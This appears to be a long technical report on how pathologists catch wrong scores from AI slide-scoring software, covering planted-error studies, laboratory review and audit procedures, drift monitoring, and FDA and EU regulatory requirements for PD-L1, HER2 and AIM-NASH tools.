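By planting errors, researchers can choose which cases the AI gets wrong, so those cases needn't be the hardest ones. The clearest example comes from breast screening. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers wrote suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

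| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the correction rate. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, and the least experienced corrected one in five. The gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because some of it comes from the help that right suggestions gave.

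These rates don't transfer directly to slide scoring, because the AI was fictitious, nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong, and mammogram ratings follow different rules from a TPS. The experiment does show that experience alone is weak protection against wrong AI suggestions, which agrees with the liver cancer study. *Automation bias in action*, a newer mammography experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gave wrong suggestions to ten British screening readers and tracked their eye movements. Eye tracking could help distinguish a reader who never looked at the right area from one who looked and then deferred to the AI.

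### The gap for PD-L1 and HER2

No published study appears to have measured how often pathologists correct wrong scores from a marketed companion diagnostic. None seems to have deliberately inserted errors into PD-L1 or HER2 scores to test whether pathologists correct them. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a 2026 test of prostate biopsy software, describes automation bias in AI-assisted pathology as "incompletely characterised".

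The existing PD-L1 and HER2 studies don't report how often pathologists correct wrong AI scores. *PD-L1 expression assessment in Angiosarcoma improves with artificial intelligence support* doesn't report how often the software, rather than the pathologist, was wrong when their scores differed widely. In *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer*, a reader study of 201 cases, the software sometimes confused cells with 1+ and 2+ staining. Pathologists agreed more after revising their scores with its help, and they called fewer tumors HER2-positive, but the agreement figures don't show whether they caught the software's mistakes. *How can artificial intelligence models assist PD-L1 expression scoring in breast cancer* had 31 pathologists score 109 images and measured accuracy as well as agreement, but it scored immune cells, not tumor cells.

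Average accuracy doesn't show how often pathologists correct wrong AI scores. In Haab and colleagues' HER2 study, the software alone was right in 80.3% of cases, and pathologists using it were right in 81.4%. The pathologists could have produced that difference by changing very few scores, or by correcting many wrong scores and changing almost as many right ones to wrong.

| If pathologists rejected this share of right AI scores | They must have corrected this share of wrong ones |
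|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 46% |

The first row describes pathologists who accept almost every AI score, and the last describes pathologists who often disagree with the software and are frequently wrong when they do. Haab's team could find out which description is more accurate without collecting new data, by reporting assisted accuracy separately for the slides the software scored correctly and those it scored incorrectly. The same analysis is possible in any reader study that has a reference standard and a saved AI score for each slide.

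### Planting errors in a PD-L1 study

A planted-error study of PD-L1 would need slides whose true scores are well established, many of them close to a cut-off. The researchers would change the AI score on a random selection of the slides and edit the overlay to match. To turn 45% into 55%, for example, they would recolor one tumor cell in ten from unstained to stained. If they changed only the number, a pathologist could notice that it didn't match the overlay, which would make the test too easy.

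The errors should also resemble the ones real software makes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which newly trained participants sorted simulated tissue samples into positive and negative by their balance of dark and light cells. The fictitious AI was always wrong on the ten samples with a 40/60 balance and right on the other 50. A PD-L1 study could copy this by making the software consistently wrong on samples just below 50%. It could include a second kind of error, such as a clump of immune cells marked as tumor, and report the correction rate for each kind separately, because a clump is easier to spot than scattered cells.

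Errors should be fairly rare, because pathologists who meet one on every third slide have good reason to become suspicious, but this means the study must be large. With errors on 5% of slides, 20 pathologists reading 200 slides each would produce 200 reads of wrong scores. That is enough to estimate the group's correction rate to within roughly 7 percentage points if the errors fall on different slides for different pathologists. Each pathologist would see only ten errors, and one who corrected all ten could still have a true correction rate as low as 74%, so the results could be used to evaluate the review arrangement but not individual pathologists.

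## Running the review in a laboratory

A laboratory can test its own pathologists with planted errors, but it first has to decide how the software fits into routine work. Professional guidance only partly covers this decision. The closest guideline is the College of American Pathologists' *Quantitative Image Analysis of HER2 Immunohistochemistry for Breast Cancer* (2019), which gives 11 recommendations for scoring HER2 with software. The College made the guideline inactive in January 2025 and no longer updates it, but says the recommendations may still be useful. The College's AI committee planned to submit a broader guide in 2026, according to *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025).

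A newer source is Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*. They report what 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) agreed to require of such software, including PD-L1 and HER2 scoring. Neither document gives a full procedure, but a laboratory can build one from them in this order:

1. Verify the software on local slides, with the laboratory's own scanner and stain.
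2. Train the reviewers, including on the software's known failures.
3. Set the reading order.
4. Define when a case goes to a second pathologist.
5. Record each decision.
6. Audit the review and watch for drift.
7. Act on what the audit shows.

### Verifying the software on local slides

The laboratory should begin by listing what could go wrong and who would notice. In its 2025 accreditation checklist, the College requires laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks in advance, and expects them to start when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow (Newitt, 2026, *2025 checklist*).

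Even FDA-approved software needs a local check before clinical use. The College of American Pathologists' *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology*, a 2019 teaching case, lets the laboratory's medical director set the number of slides and the pass mark. It takes a minimum of 60 cases from the College's guideline on slide scanning, and its imaginary laboratory uses 200.

Sixty slides are enough to find a constant error but not to measure errors at a cut-off. Suppose the differences between the software's scores and the pathologists' have a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 60 slides with some staining, the average difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a constant error of 4 points would probably show. But if the software and the pathologists agree about eligibility on 57 of the 60 slides, or 95%, the true agreement rate could be from about 86% to 98%. Few of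 the slides would be difficult cases near a cut-off. In the earlier example of 1,000 lung cancer patients, 42 had true scores of 46% to 53%, so 60 consecutive cases would include two or three in that range. The laboratory should add slides near each cut-off and report their results separately.

For software that measures an established marker, Aldea and colleagues require a comparison with at least two experts who see neither the AI scores nor each other's. They suggest reporting agreement at each cut-off and briefly auditing the kinds of error, such as immune cells counted as tumor. They consider this class of software low-risk, partly because experts can easily verify its output. Experts can easily spot a clump of misclassified cells but not a small constant error, so the local comparison matters more than Aldea and colleagues imply.

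The scanner and the stain each need a separate check. *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating the scanning process separately from the software, and supports scanning the same slides on two machines to show that results carry over between them. The laboratory should compare average scores as well as categories, because the constant 4-point error in the earlier example still left 98% agreement at the 50% cut-off. For markers such as HER2 and PD-L1, the College of American Pathologists recommends validating each combination of antibody clone and scoring system separately. That recommendation covers the stain, but the software also needs validating for each combination, because it may have learned from slides stained with a different clone.

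As a last step, the laboratory can run the software silently for a few weeks, so that it scores live cases but nobody sees the results. Aldea and colleagues suggest limited testing of this general kind, inside the real workflow, for tools meant for local use. A silent run also produces pairs of software and pathologist scores that can't have influenced each other, which makes them a useful baseline for later.

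### Training reviewers on known failures

The College of American Pathologists recommends training staff specifically in the technology. It also expects the pathologist who finalizes the case to check the region analyzed, the annotated image and the results. Casu proposes adding hands-on exercises with cases in which the AI is demonstrably wrong.

The local verification supplies the training cases. A training set might include a failed stain with its control, a duct of non-invasive tumor scored as invasive, and immune cells scattered among tumor cells. It also needs plenty of slides that the software scored correctly, or reviewers may simply learn to reject its scores. Some slides should carry a score 4 points too low, so that reviewers discover which errors they can't see.

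There is little reason to expect training alone to solve the problem. Casu gives no measurements of its effect. An hour of training did little to improve consistency in Cooper and colleagues' PD-L1 study, and wrong software output misled pathologists at every level of experience in the liver cancer study. A laboratory can measure the effect by testing reviewers on one set of wrong scores before training and a different set afterwards.

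### Reading order and safeguards against over-reliance

Four safeguards are worth considering. All of them cost pathologist time, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Field it comes from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record one's own score before seeing the AI score | Indirect | Psychology, automation research, radiology | A full unaided read |
| Give a reason for accepting as well as overriding | An argument, without measurements | Interface design | Seconds per slide, and a risk of rote answers |
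| Flag scores near a cut-off | Errors and disagreements cluster there | Pathology | Second reads |
| Protect reading time | One experiment, with a modest effect | Pathology | Fewer slides per session |

Having the pathologist record an independent read before seeing the AI score has the strongest rationale, because a score they haven't seen can't anchor them. Casu recommends this based on automation research and cognitive psychology, but calls it only "a plausible strategy". The mammography experiment gives some indirect support, since radiologists who saw wrong suggestions often followed them. It didn't test whether they would have followed fewer wrong suggestions if they had recorded their own rating first.

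A laboratory can keep most of the software's time saving by hiding the AI score on only one randomly chosen slide in ten until the pathologist has entered a read. This wouldn't protect the other nine patients, but it would show how far the software and the pathologists differ when the pathologists haven't seen the score.

If pathologists must give a reason only when they override the AI, accepting its score is easier, and a busy pathologist may do so. Casu argues that dismissing a clear recommendation takes mental effort and that prompts to verify can reduce uncritical acceptance, but gives no figures. If the form offers "agree with AI" as a reason, reviewers will soon click it without thinking. It is better to ask for something a colleague could check, such as marks on two areas the reviewer examined at high magnification.

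The evidence for flagging scores near a cut-off comes from pathology studies, including the PD-L1 re-examination and Deman and colleagues' HER2 study, in which disagreements clustered around the cut-offs. Those studies show where errors matter, but they didn't test whether a flag leads anyone to correct them. The flag should appear only after any independent read, because a warning that the AI score is close to 50% reveals roughly what the score is.

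The evidence on reading time comes from Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, in which a 10-second limit made participants rely somewhat more on the AI but didn't make harmful switches more common. A countdown on a small image patch is very different from a long worklist. Limiting the number of slides per session is probably more useful than a compulsory delay on each slide, because a reviewer can spend the delay looking at something else.

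### When a second pathologist reads the slide

The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) strongly recommends procedures for reviewing cases to detect disagreements and possible errors, and doing so in time to benefit the patient. For a companion diagnostic, that means before the oncologist acts on the score. A laboratory could send a slide to a second pathologist in any of these cases:

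- The independent read and the AI score fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.
- They differ by more than 10 points.
- Either score is within 4 points of a cut-off.
- The first pathologist wants to override the AI score without being able to name a fault.
- The slide is in a random sample of the remaining cases, say one in 20.

The random sample matters because the other rules miss mistakes that the pathologist and the software both make. The second pathologist should score the slide before seeing either earlier score.

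In the 1,000-patient example, the 42 patients with true scores of 46% to 53% would add about 4% to the second-read workload. Including the 90 patients at 1% to 4% would bring the increase to about 13%, before counting patients just below 1%.

A second read adds only a little certainty when a score is close to the cut-off. If a slide's true score is 52% and pathologists' unaided reads scatter around it with a standard deviation of 9 points, a single read falls at or above the 50% cut-off about 59% of the time. The average of two such reads does so about 62% of the time. The report should therefore give the percentage and mention that it is within the usual range of disagreement around the cut-off, so that the oncologist knows the result is a close call.

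### The decision record

The College recommends keeping the software's results and the algorithm's metadata, and stating in the pathology report that the laboratory used image analysis. A laboratory that wants to audit its review needs to record more than that. The table shows a record for one invented slide.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AI score | 47% (4,700 of 10,000 cells) | Comparison with other scores |
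| Independent read, if any | 52%, entered before the AI score appeared | Weight of advice, average offset |
| Final score | 51% | Changes across a cut-off |
| Reason | Faint membranes missed in two marked areas | Separates faults from differences of estimate |
| Time spent | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Finds acceptances after a few seconds |
| Software version | 2.1 | Comparison before and after an update |
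| Scanner | Scanner B, standard settings | Traces an offset to one machine |
| Stain batch | Antibody lot, staining run and control result | Traces an offset to one batch |
| Changes to the scored region | None | Finds overrides made by redrawing the tumor |
| Reviewer and location | Reviewer 4, site code 02 | Training, and reporting of remote reads |

The location is included partly because the College's checklist requires the patient's report to identify a remote reading site by address or code, according to Newitt (2026).

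The system should save the AI score automatically and lock the pathologist's independent read once the AI score appears. Otherwise, a pathologist embarrassed by a large gap between the two scores can change the read to hide it. Laboratories should interpret review times cautiously, because a slide can be open while nobody is reading it. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can check a large tumor for scattered immune cells in five seconds.

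### Why a low override rate proves little

Once the record exists, the easiest figure to calculate is the share of AI scores that pathologists override. Two laboratories can have the same override rate for opposite reasons, as in this example with 1,000 slides from each laboratory.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong AI scores that pathologists corrected | 18 | 15 |
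| Right AI scores that pathologists made wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong final scores | 4 | 90 |

Both laboratories override 2% of scores. In laboratory A, the software makes few errors and the reviewers catch 90% of them. In laboratory B, the software is wrong five times as often and the reviewers catch 15% of its errors. The manager of laboratory B might take the low override rate as a sign that the software is reliable.

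Casu suggests tracking who overturned whom and whether the human or the AI was right. That would show whether the overrides were justified, but laboratory B's main problem is the 85 wrong scores that nobody overrode. To find those, the laboratory has to re-examine a sample of accepted scores or plant scores it already knows are wrong.

### Auditing with planted errors

Suppose a laboratory plants 60 wrong AI scores over a year and its reviewers catch 45. The catch rate is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates compatible with that result:

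(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval for the share of planted errors that reviewers catch is about 63% to 84%. If the software is wrong on 5% of patients' slides and reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, 8 to 19 patients in every 1,000 would still receive a wrong score after review.

The interval is too narrow if the 60 reads aren't independent. Ten slides each shown to six reviewers provide less information than 60 different slides, because one obvious error can account for six catches. Sixty errors are also too few to detect modest changes. A fall from 75% one year to 65% the next could easily be due to chance.

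The total can conceal a serious weakness, so the laboratory should plant several kinds of error. The 45 catches might break down like this:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clump of immune cells marked as tumor | 20 | 20 | 100% (84–100%) |
| Immune cells scattered through the tumor | 20 | 16 | 80% (58–92%) |
| Faint membranes missed across the slide | 20 | 9 | 45% (26–66%) |

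This laboratory can rely on its reviewers to catch errors involving clumps but needs another safeguard for errors involving faint membranes. The audit should also include correctly scored slides, perhaps 19 for each planted error, to measure how often reviewers reject correct scores.

### Planting errors without risk to patients

The laboratory should never plant a false AI score in a live case. Even if the pathologist sees the true score before the report goes out, the false one may already have swayed their judgment. An interruption or a software fault could also cause the wrong result to be released.

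Testing reviewers on archived slides is safer than mixing dummy cases into the normal worklist. The laboratory can copy the slides, remove the patients' details, alter the scores and overlays, and place them in a test version of the system with no connection to the reporting system. Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are in a test, so the catch rate is probably an upper limit on the rate in routine work. Dummy cases in the normal worklist are more realistic, but they require a technical block that stops their results from reaching a medical record or a bill.

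The laboratory may need the manufacturer's help to edit an overlay. If the manufacturer won't help, the laboratory can use slides that the software scored incorrectly during local verification. The errors on these slides are real, but pathologists often find the same slides hard. Enough time should have passed for reviewers to have forgotten the slides. The College's slide-scanning guideline, as summarized in Guideline Central's *Validating Whole Slide Imaging for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology*, sets a minimum of two weeks between readings of the same slide, but months would be better for a memorable case.

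Reviewers should know that audits happen, though not when, and should see their missed errors afterwards. Using the results to discipline individuals would encourage pathologists to override all the AI's scores. The laboratory also needs a plan for archived slides whose original scores turn out to be wrong, because the patients may still be choosing treatment.

### Detecting drift

Planted errors test the reviewers but do not detect changes in the stain, the scanner or the software. Aldea and colleagues call for continuous automated monitoring after adoption, with alerts that lead to an investigation of the cause. Control slides are the most direct way to detect such changes, and using two kinds together can distinguish the possible causes.

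A laboratory can use two controls to help find out why AI scores have shifted. The first is a single stained slide that the laboratory rescans every week. If its score moves, the scanner or software has probably changed, although stain also fades with age. The second is a fresh section from a block of control tissue, stained with each batch. If only the fresh section's score moves, the likely cause is the stain. The control tissue should have many faintly stained cells, because a strongly positive control can hide a slightly weak stain.

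Suppose the fresh control normally scores 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. An alert at three standard deviations, below 44% or above 56%, would rarely go off by chance. But if the stain weakens and the score drops by 4 points, each run has only a 16% chance of triggering the alert. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, so the limits become 47% and 53%, and the chance of detecting the same drop rises to 84%.

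A laboratory can monitor the share of patients who test positive at no cost, but how well this detects a fault depends on the cut-off. In the 1,000-patient example, software that reads 4 points low reduces the share of patients scoring at or above 50% from 31.6% to 29.6%. A laboratory would need about 4,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that change. At the 1% cut-off, the same fault reduces the share from 66% to 57%, and the laboratory would need only about 220 patients to have the same chance of detecting it. The laboratory should therefore monitor the 1% rate even if its oncologists mostly use the 50% cut-off.

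The positive rate can change without any scoring error, for example if a new referring hospital sends patients with more advanced disease or oncologists start testing a different group. Such changes have less effect on the gap between AI scores and independent reads, because both come from the same slides. If the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points, 50 pairs would measure its average to within about 3 points either way. A weak stain can lower both scores, so the gap won't reliably reveal it, and the laboratory still needs control slides.

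### Acting on the results

The laboratory should decide how it will respond to control results before it sees them. If a control falls outside its limits, the pathologists score by hand until someone finds the cause. They also have to re-examine the slides of patients scored since the last good control, starting with those near a cut-off, and correct any wrong reports. At 20 patients a week, that means about 20 slides if the control is run weekly and more than 80 if it is run monthly.

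If the catch rate is poor, the laboratory should address the specific type of error that reviewers missed. If they overlook scattered immune cells, the laboratory can require a cell-by-cell check of several sample areas and then repeat that part of the audit. If they still miss faint membranes, urging them again to look carefully is unlikely to help. The laboratory could instead tighten its stain controls, ask the manufacturer for a correction, or stop using the software on faintly stained tumors.

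After a software update, the laboratory repeats part of the procedure. The College's teaching case requires revalidation when the algorithm changes, and Aldea and colleagues ask at minimum for a comparison with the previous version. The slides from the original verification are well suited to this. The laboratory should count how many of their scores cross a cut-off in each direction, because an update can improve average accuracy and still make some patients wrongly ineligible.

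## Documenting the review for regulators

A laboratory's records describe the review at one site. Before the software goes on sale, its manufacturer has to describe the same review to regulators and give evidence that it works. The type of file and the standard of proof depend on what the software is for.

| Software | Main file | What the manufacturer must show | Where the pathologist's role appears |
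|---|---|---|---|
| Companion diagnostic, United States | Premarket approval application | Reasonable assurance that the test is safe and effective for its intended use | Intended use, instructions, clinical study |
| Scoring aid, United States | Premarket notification, or 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, plus any special controls | Adjunct statement, training, reader study |
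| Companion diagnostic, European Union | Technical documentation for class C | Scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance | Intended purpose, instructions, summary of safety and performance |
| Drug-trial tool, either region | Qualification submission | Reliable performance within one context of use | Context of use |

The description of the review has to be the same throughout the file. If the instructions tell pathologists to read the whole slide, but the pathologists in the clinical study looked only at the overlay, the study tested a different procedure from the one on sale.

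### Premarket approval for companion diagnostics

FDA has generally put companion diagnostics based on immunohistochemistry in its highest risk class, which requires premarket approval. The manufacturer must show that the test selects patients who benefit from the drug, usually with evidence from the drug's own trial.

This is awkward if pathologists scored the trial slides by eye and the manufacturer wants to sell software-assisted scoring. The manufacturer can have pathologists rescore the stored slides with the software, then check whether the drug still works in the patients the new method selects. Suppose the trial enrolled 300 patients with a manual TPS of 50% or more, and assisted scoring puts 280 of them at or above the cut-off, along with 20 patients whom the trial turned away. Those 20 would be one in 15 of the new eligible group, and the trial can't show how they would have responded.

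The rescoring should use the final score after review, since that is the score the oncologist would receive. Raw AI scores don't show how often pathologists would move patients across the cut-off. For a test such as the one for TROP2, whose score a pathologist can't recompute, the file can claim that the pathologist checks the specimen, the control tissue and the tumor region, but it shouldn't claim that the pathologist verifies the score.

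### Clearance and special controls for scoring aids

In February 2023, FDA assigned class II, its middle risk class, to software that helps pathologists with digital slides. According to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA Down Classifies AI Software Algorithm Devices*, this gives manufacturers a less burdensome route to clearance if they reduce the risks. FDA's conditions, known as special controls, are in section 864.3750 of its regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*.

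This section may not cover every scoring aid. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* lists two products authorized under it, Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read, both for detecting prostate cancer. FDA cleared the Virtuoso HER2 system 12 years before the section existed. A manufacturer should therefore ask FDA which regulation applies. The special controls don't formally govern a test that needs premarket approval, but they are a useful guide to the evidence FDA expects.

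| Special control | Consequence for the review |
|---|---|
| A statement that the software is an adjunct | The software can't issue the final score alone |
| A statement that users also carry out a complete standard-of-care evaluation of the slide image | The pathologist still has to read the slide |
| A description of the intended users and recommended training | The file says who may review scores and how they prepare |
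| A description of situations in which the software may fail | Reviewers know when to distrust a score |
| A precision study covering operators, scanners and sites | The file shows how much the result varies with the equipment |
| A study of intended users with and without the software | The file shows what the software does to pathologists' accuracy |

The second statement limits how quick a review can be. If standard care includes estimating the TPS, a pathologist who opens a slide, sees the software's score of 55% and agrees after a glance at the overlay hasn't followed the label. A manufacturer that advertises faster reads should explain which part of the evaluation the software shortens. A strict input check, in which the software's score is final, is incompatible with adjunct use.

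The list of possible failures is useful only if the pathologist can act on it. A warning that the software "may miss faint staining" doesn't help a pathologist who can't see the error. The instructions could require manual scoring when the control stains more weakly than a reference image, or when the tumor has fewer than a stated number of cells.

FDA requires the reader study to report measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity and specificity, and to include enough difficult cases to calculate confidence intervals for relevant subgroups. Studies that measure only agreement, like those of Solass and Deman and their colleagues, would therefore not be enough. The label must also break down the results by factors such as user experience and scanner, where these apply.

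eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories* requires makers of whole-slide imaging systems to evaluate the user interface through a detailed human factors process, which tests whether people can use a device without making dangerous mistakes. Surprisingly, the section on AI software has no equivalent, so the explicit requirement covers the viewer but not the score and overlay that appear in it. FDA may still ask for a usability test under its general device rules, and a manufacturer that relies on pathologists to catch errors would be unwise to omit one.

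### FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. Morrison Foerster (2025) says the January 2025 draft covers the contents of marketing submissions and the software's design, development, deployment and maintenance. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), FDA made finalizing the draft a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year on October 1, 2026. A year earlier, FDA had put it on a second-tier list with guidance on human factors information. Even final guidance contains recommendations rather than binding rules, so a manufacturer shouldn't cite the draft as proof of what FDA requires.

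FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains when software for health professionals isn't a medical device. This exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images, so slide-scoring software remains regulated. The guidance can still cause confusion because it used to discuss automation bias. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that FDA's January 2026 revision removed automation bias from one of the tests for the exemption. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) adds that FDA still considers whether a decision is urgent, because hurried clinicians are more at risk of automation bias.

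### Software changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer can ask FDA to agree to certain updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes after clearance or approval without a new marketing application for each one, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

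The plan describes the changes, the tests that each must pass, and the likely effects on benefits and risks. For a PD-L1 scoring aid, it might look like this:

- The change: retraining the software to work with a second scanner.
- The test slides: 300 slides that played no part in training, including 100 with scores near a cut-off.
- The limits: an average shift of no more than 1 point from the version FDA first authorized, and no more than 2% of slides crossing the 50% cut-off in either direction.
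- The effect on review: a new usability test if the overlay changes, and a new reader study if pathologists use the score differently.

The last item is easy to overlook because the algorithm may stay the same. If pathologists previously had to enter their own score before seeing the AI score, an update that shows the AI score as soon as the slide opens removes the independent read. A change that makes the software's score final changes the intended use, so it would normally need a new submission.

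### Class C and the medicines-agency consultation

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation puts companion diagnostics in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. The manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that EU governments authorize to assess devices. Before issuing the certificate, the notified body must ask a medicines regulator whether the test is suitable for use with the drug. For new cancer drugs, that regulator is the European Medicines Agency. It has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by another 60 days.

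The medicines regulator bases its opinion on drafts of the instructions for use and the summary of safety and performance, so the pathologist's role has to be clear in both. If pathologists in the drug trial scored slides unaided and the draft instructions describe a side-by-side review, the file should explain why the new arrangement would select the same patients.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error as far as possible, taking into account users' training and working conditions. A usability test is the natural way to show they have done this, although the regulation has no special rule for AI scores.

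### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which generally include software in a companion diagnostic because a notified body has to assess the test. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (automation bias).

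The awareness requirement in Article 14 is easy to meet. A manufacturer could argue that a warning and an hour of training are enough, although experienced readers in the mammography experiment also followed wrong suggestions. The article doesn't limit how many errors a reviewer may miss or specify how to count them.

The power to override may matter more in practice. Article 14 refers to disregarding the output "in any particular situation". The AIM-NASH procedure bars pathologists from changing a liver score by one grade, and a companion diagnostic that did the same for HER2 scores could be hard to reconcile with that wording. But the duty applies only as far as is proportionate, so a manufacturer might defend the limit with evidence that it prevents more errors than it causes.

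These duties don't apply to diagnostics yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including diagnostics. Software already on sale by then generally comes under the duties only if its maker significantly changes the design, so a major update could make Article 14 apply.

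A separate proposal, made by the European Commission in December 2025, could change this again by moving medical devices and diagnostics to another part of the AI Act's annex. The high-risk duties, including Article 14, would then apply to diagnostics only through later rules for that sector. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a manufacturer should check its status before deciding what to include in the file.

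### The AIM-NASH context of use

The European Medicines Agency's qualification of AIM-NASH is the best public example of how a regulator documents the pathologist's role. AIM-NASH is a tool for drug trials, not a companion diagnostic. The agency adopted its opinion "without prejudice" to the diagnostics regulation and the AI Act, so a company can't use the opinion as evidence that it complies with either law.

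The context of use defines the tool as "an aid to a single central pathologist". It covers enrollment and outcomes in phase 2 and phase 3 trials and is limited to slides from one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. The pathologist first confirms that the sample is usable and looks for additional findings, then accepts or rejects each of the four scores.

The wording of the context of use changed during the review. In 2023, PathAI proposed describing the tool as "an aid to the pathologist" and stating that it fits into trials without "introducing new risk to patients". The agreed version specifies one central pathologist, which makes clear that the tool can replace a panel, and omits the statement about risk. Both changes are improvements, because a context of use should define a use, and safety claims belong with the evidence.

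But the context of use doesn't mention the two-point rule. Someone who read only that paragraph would think the pathologist could reject any score they disagreed with. The rule appears later in the opinion, in the description of the workflow. That description also refers to a "local or central" pathologist, while the context of use specifies a central one. A companion diagnostic file should put any limit on overrides next to the statement that the pathologist may reject a score.

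### The locked version and requalification

PathAI locked the AIM-NASH models once they had met preset criteria on slides held back from training, and only then began the validation studies. If a company adjusts its software after seeing the validation results, the test is no longer independent. PathAI also fixed the versions of the supporting software and gave each model an identifier, so it could recreate the conditions later.

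The qualification is valid only for this locked version. The European Medicines Agency says that major changes, such as a relevant amount of new training data or relevant technical changes, might require requalification. PathAI defines a major change more broadly, as anything that affects safety or effectiveness. Its examples include new equipment, a different quality-control method, a new product feature and a launch in another country.

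The agency has no procedure for updating an existing qualification. PathAI therefore has to document even minor changes to its tool, and any drug company that used the tool has to present them when it applies to market its drug. Because the application depends partly on PathAI's software records, the drug company's contract with PathAI should guarantee access to them. If the tool has several major changes, the drug company would have to discuss beforehand with the agency whether the agency can assess them within the drug application.

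The agency also asked PathAI what would happen if many small changes added up to a large one. PathAI agreed that this could happen and said the pathologist's involvement would help evaluate such changes. This is a weak safeguard, because small, consistent shifts don't show on single slides. Suppose PathAI compares each update only with the previous version and allows up to 3% of slides to change. Five updates that each lower the fibrosis stage on a different 2% of slides would all pass, but the fifth would differ from the qualified version on 10% of slides. Comparing every update with the qualified version would reveal the shift.

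### Monitoring one-point and two-point disagreements

PathAI's monitoring plan tracks how often pathologists differ from the software by one point and by two. It also covers changes in the patient population and checks the software against consensus scores from pathologists. PathAI must investigate significant shifts, and its reports go to the agency in drug applications that use AIM-NASH results.

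The plan includes additional cases at scores that were rare in the training data. Only 3.6% of the images used to train the fibrosis overlays came from stage 0 biopsies, and 4.5% came from stage 1. For lobular inflammation, 57 of 6,227 images (0.9%) had a score of 0. PathAI gave rare examples more weight during training, but the software still had few of them to learn from.

One-point disagreements are much more useful than two-point disagreements for finding a problem quickly, because they are more common. If the one-point rate doubles from 18% to 36%, comparing about 95 biopsies from before the change with 95 from after it would detect the increase 80% of the time. Detecting a doubling of the two-point rate from 1% to 2% equally reliably would take about 2,300 biopsies in each period, more than many trials collect.

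A rising one-point rate could mean that the software has drifted, that new pathologists grade differently or that the patients have changed. A falling rate may mean that reviewers have stopped looking carefully. The comparison with consensus scores can help separate these explanations. The rates also depend on pathologists recording one-point differences even when the final score doesn't change, so the system should ask pathologists for their own grade.

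### Sensitivity analysis of rejected slides

The agency advises a sensitivity analysis that repeats a trial's main calculation using the AI scores even for slides where pathologists rejected them.

In this invented trial, 200 patients take the drug and 200 take a placebo. Pathologists reject the AI fibrosis score on eight follow-up slides, five from the drug group and three from the placebo group.

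| Scores used for the eight rejected slides | Improved on the drug | Improved on placebo | Difference | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists' | 70 (35%) | 50 (25%) | 10 points | 0.03 |
| AI | 67 (33.5%) | 52 (26%) | 7.5 points | 0.10 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect, and trials usually require it to be below 0.05. Here, the trial's success depends on 2% of the slides. The example is deliberately lopsided, and this pattern would be unusual if the pathologists didn't know who had received the drug. But planning the analysis in advance prevents a company from later choosing whichever result it prefers.

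The analysis leaves out one-point disagreements, which are far more common than rejections. A second analysis could replace the AI score with the pathologist's own grade on those slides. This would probably be more informative, but it is possible only if the trial saved those grades.

### FDA's qualification of AIM-NASH

FDA qualified AIM-NASH on December 8, 2025, about nine months after the European opinion and almost six years after PathAI first met with FDA about the tool (FDA, 2025). FDA's public announcement is much shorter than the 71-page European opinion, but the two can still be compared.

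| | European Medicines Agency | FDA's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist's role | One central pathologist accepts or rejects each score | Pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation" |
| What the pathologist examines | The sample, any additional findings and the AI output | The whole-slide image and the AI output |
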